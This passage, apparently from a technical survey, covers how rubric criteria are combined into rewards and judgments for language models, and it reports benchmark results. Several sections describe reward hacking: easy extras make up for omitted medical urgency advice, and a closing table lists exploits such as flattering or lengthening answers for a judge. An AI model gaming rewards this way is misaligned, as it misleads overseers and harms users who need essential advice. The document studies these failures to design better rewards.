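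VerIF avoided the general loss of quality seen in models trained on surface checks alone. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, though it had plenty of room to improve, since the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. *QUBRIC* (2026) found more of a trade-off. Training only on constraints that code can verify gave a score of 89.4 on IFEval but lowered scores on Arena-Hard. QUBRIC's own method, which rewrites requests and rubrics together, gained 5.5 points on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and lost 1.7 on IFEval.

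### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

A weighted sum lets answer B make up for 14 extra words with a good explanation, which is often what the user wants. It also lets a model make up for leaving out something essential by adding easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the same criteria but different ways of combining them.

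DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave each model two scores. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
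| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rating of the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

A weighted sum pays the same for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to drink water, if their weights are equal, although the reminder is much easier to write. Grouping changes the incentive. If the model meets each criterion independently, then raising its chance of meeting one criterion pays in proportion to

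(group's weight / total weight) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group).

If the model gets the urgency right only 10% of the time, a reminder in the same group earns at most a tenth of the group's weight on average. ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Even before any training, the weighted sum gave an incentive to name items without discussing them. In edits to the starting model's answers to 300 cases, naming an extra item this way raised the sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. With grouped criteria, naming the item lowered the reward by 0.3.

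Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to gaps in the rubrics. These results show that how the criteria are combined also matters, because grouping them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording. Different weights did not help (25.3), and neither did answers that were 42% shorter (27.1).

Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the results don't show that strict requirements are best. A single rating of the whole list also worked about as well, and it was the best variant in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately, but none brought appropriateness back to its starting level either. The drop in appropriateness also depends on the task, since appropriateness rose by 16 points when the weighted sum was used for writing.

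### Required criteria

A more direct way to protect an essential criterion is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if any required criterion fails, much as the veto on resist criteria does. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, applies such a gate to its weighted sum. It also lets a failed program check override the judge's verdict on the same criterion. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a machining program must pass a collision test before it earns any points for how closely the simulated part matches the intended shape.

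A gate can also tolerate small faults. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score below 1. One slightly incomplete explanation would therefore not reduce the reward to zero. A separate gate covers repetition loops and mixed languages.

He and colleagues used the extreme case, an all-or-nothing reward that requires every criterion to be met. It beat partial credit overall and on complex single requests (66.4% against 49.8%), but did worse on instructions carried over from earlier turns (56.4% against 64.4%). An equal mix of the two rewards reportedly scored 55.7% overall, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so it is unclear whether mixing helped.

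Equal weights in a weighted sum don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge with continuous scores may separate passes from failures by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another. In the grandparents' example, "is engaging" has the same weight as the word limit, but the two answers' ratings differ by only 0.5, so the rating separates their total scores by 0.07, while the word limit separates them by 0.14.

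### Criteria that depend on one another

A response should get credit for some criteria only if it also meets another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) built this rule into ComplexBench, which they present in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. One of its requests is to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The painting is the Mona Lisa, which contains no animal, so a model that answers in English fails every criterion for the Chinese branch, even if its description is excellent. When a request sets several tasks in sequence, the criteria for a later task also depend on those for the task before it.

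With verdicts of 1 and 0, the rule is

final verdict = own verdict × (product of the verdicts on all prerequisites).

Suppose the grandparents' rubric requires a correct explanation of "hash" and then a statement of how the hash exposes tampering. A reply that calls a hash a password would fail both requirements, because the second depends on the first.

People compared 500 pairs of replies, choosing one or declaring a tie. ComplexBench's scores agreed with them 61.4% of the time with dependencies and 57.4% without, while a single rating from 1 to 10 agreed 51.2% of the time. On the 17% of questions that a program could decide, the judge alone agreed with people 82.0% of the time, compared with 95.4% when a model picked out the relevant passage and code checked it.

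Dependencies also spread the judge's mistakes. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each prerequisite, a correct statement with three prerequisites loses its credit about 14% of the time. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) includes dependencies in training by building a graph of the criteria for each request, and it can use the judge's scores as probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts.

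### Pairs that a rubric cannot rank

With the weights in the grandparents' example, B beats A. If the word limit's weight were above 4.5 and the other weights stayed the same, A would win. A rubric that listed the five items without weights would therefore not determine a winner.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for a judge naming a winner in such a case without stating the priority it relied on. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, measures how often this happens. Its tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, are simple enough for a program to verify everything. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word.

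The researchers generated four answers to each of 700 tasks and compared every pair of answers to the same task, which gave 4,200 pairs. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the answers had identical results. The remaining 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer was better on at least one criterion.

One conflict arises in grading two answers to the question "Which is larger, 66 or 11?" Both answers are correct, follow the format and contain the required word. Answer A includes both supporting facts but exceeds the nine-word limit, while Answer B stays within the limit but omits one of the facts. The rubric doesn't rank brevity against completeness, so neither answer wins.

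Pan and colleagues first gave six open models, with reasoning switched off, a list of which answer won each criterion, so the models didn't have to read the answers themselves. They instructed the models to return "underdetermined" for conflicts and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. All six models judged every conflict-free pair correctly, but they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts.

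Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, chose whichever answer came first in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same when the order changed. All 577 favoured the answer that won more criteria, so the models were counting criteria even though the prompt had forbidden it.

Pan and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to ask six models which answer was better overall in 849 conflicts that would remain unresolved even if correctness mattered most and completeness came next. The prompt allowed a tie, but the models named a winner in 96.6% to 100% of the conflicts.

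Reasoning nearly eliminated the violations when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning switched on broke it twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. GPT-6.1 Sol, reading the full answers, never broke it in 400 judgments. Without the rule, the model named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it gave no reason for putting one criterion above another. It named a winner 5% of the time when each answer led on one criterion, 66% when one answer led on two criteria and the other on one, and 96% when the split was four to one.

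Counting criteria is a reasonable rule if someone has chosen it. When a judge applies it without saying so, the result depends on how the writer divided the rubric. Splitting "explains blockchain clearly" into three criteria would triple its influence, even though the user's priorities haven't changed. A rubric writer can avoid this by stating weights or required criteria, having the judge grade each criterion separately, and having a program combine the grades.

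That program needs correct verdicts. Pan and colleagues also used ordinary chatbot answers, choosing 23 conflicts on which four people agreed about which answer won each criterion. GPT-6.1 Sol had the explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. It applied the rule correctly every time, but in those 16 judgments its own verdicts on the criteria showed no conflict.

People also reach different verdicts on the same criteria, so a precise rule for combining criteria can't make one person's verdicts stand in for another's. Under one such rule, a winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In a larger set of human ratings, this rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own verdicts, but in 28.8% when it used the average of three other people's verdicts.

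A rubric that gives a range for each criterion's weight can settle more cases than a strict rule. In HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons with four criteria, the strict rule decided 78.0% of comparisons. Allowing each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight raised this to 80.5%, because an answer that won three criteria and lost one then always came out ahead. The added decisions were less reliable, contradicting the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the strict rule.

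### Cost, speed and what remains open to gaming

A program can count words or combine verdicts in almost no time, but a judge model is much slower. In VerIF's training, QwQ-32B ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to grade a batch of 512 replies, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts. The smaller judge took 120 seconds on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the model trained with QwQ.

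At one minute per reply, a person would need eight and a half hours for the same batch. Human review is therefore practical only for a small share of the outputs, and a combining rule can help choose them. On HUMAINE, counting criteria produced 26,710 winners. The looser weights left 8.3% of these undecided, and that group contained 54% of the cases where the count contradicted the person's overall choice. Reviewers would still have to correct the errors. The criterion scores also came from people, so a judge's errors might be harder to find this way.

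Each arrangement leaves a different opening for a model in training:

| Arrangement | What a model can exploit |
|---|---|
| Surface checks alone | Nothing tests the answer, so "Banks!" earns full marks |
| Weighted sum | Easy criteria make up for a missing essential one |
| Required surface criteria | Once the form is right, the other criteria can still make up for one another |
| Required semantic criteria | A hint that the judge mistakes for an explanation opens the gate |
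| VerIF's average | A reply can ignore everything the judge checks and still earn half the reward |
| A large weight on a vague rating | The judge's taste for length, flattery or confidence |

A small weight on the vague rating limits what a model can gain from the judge's taste, but it also limits the reward for real quality. CALIF avoids the judge's taste by basing its bonus on likelihood instead of a rating. Flattery has no effect on code checks, which may have mattered in VerIF's experiments. The reward grew more when the judge checked every constraint than when only code was used. Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because a judge is easier to exploit.

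False rejections also lower the score more when the check is a gate. Suppose the word limit is 120, and IFEval's counter splits "record-book" in two and so counts 121 words in a good 120-word explanation. A weighted sum takes away one seventh of the score, but a gate takes away all of it.
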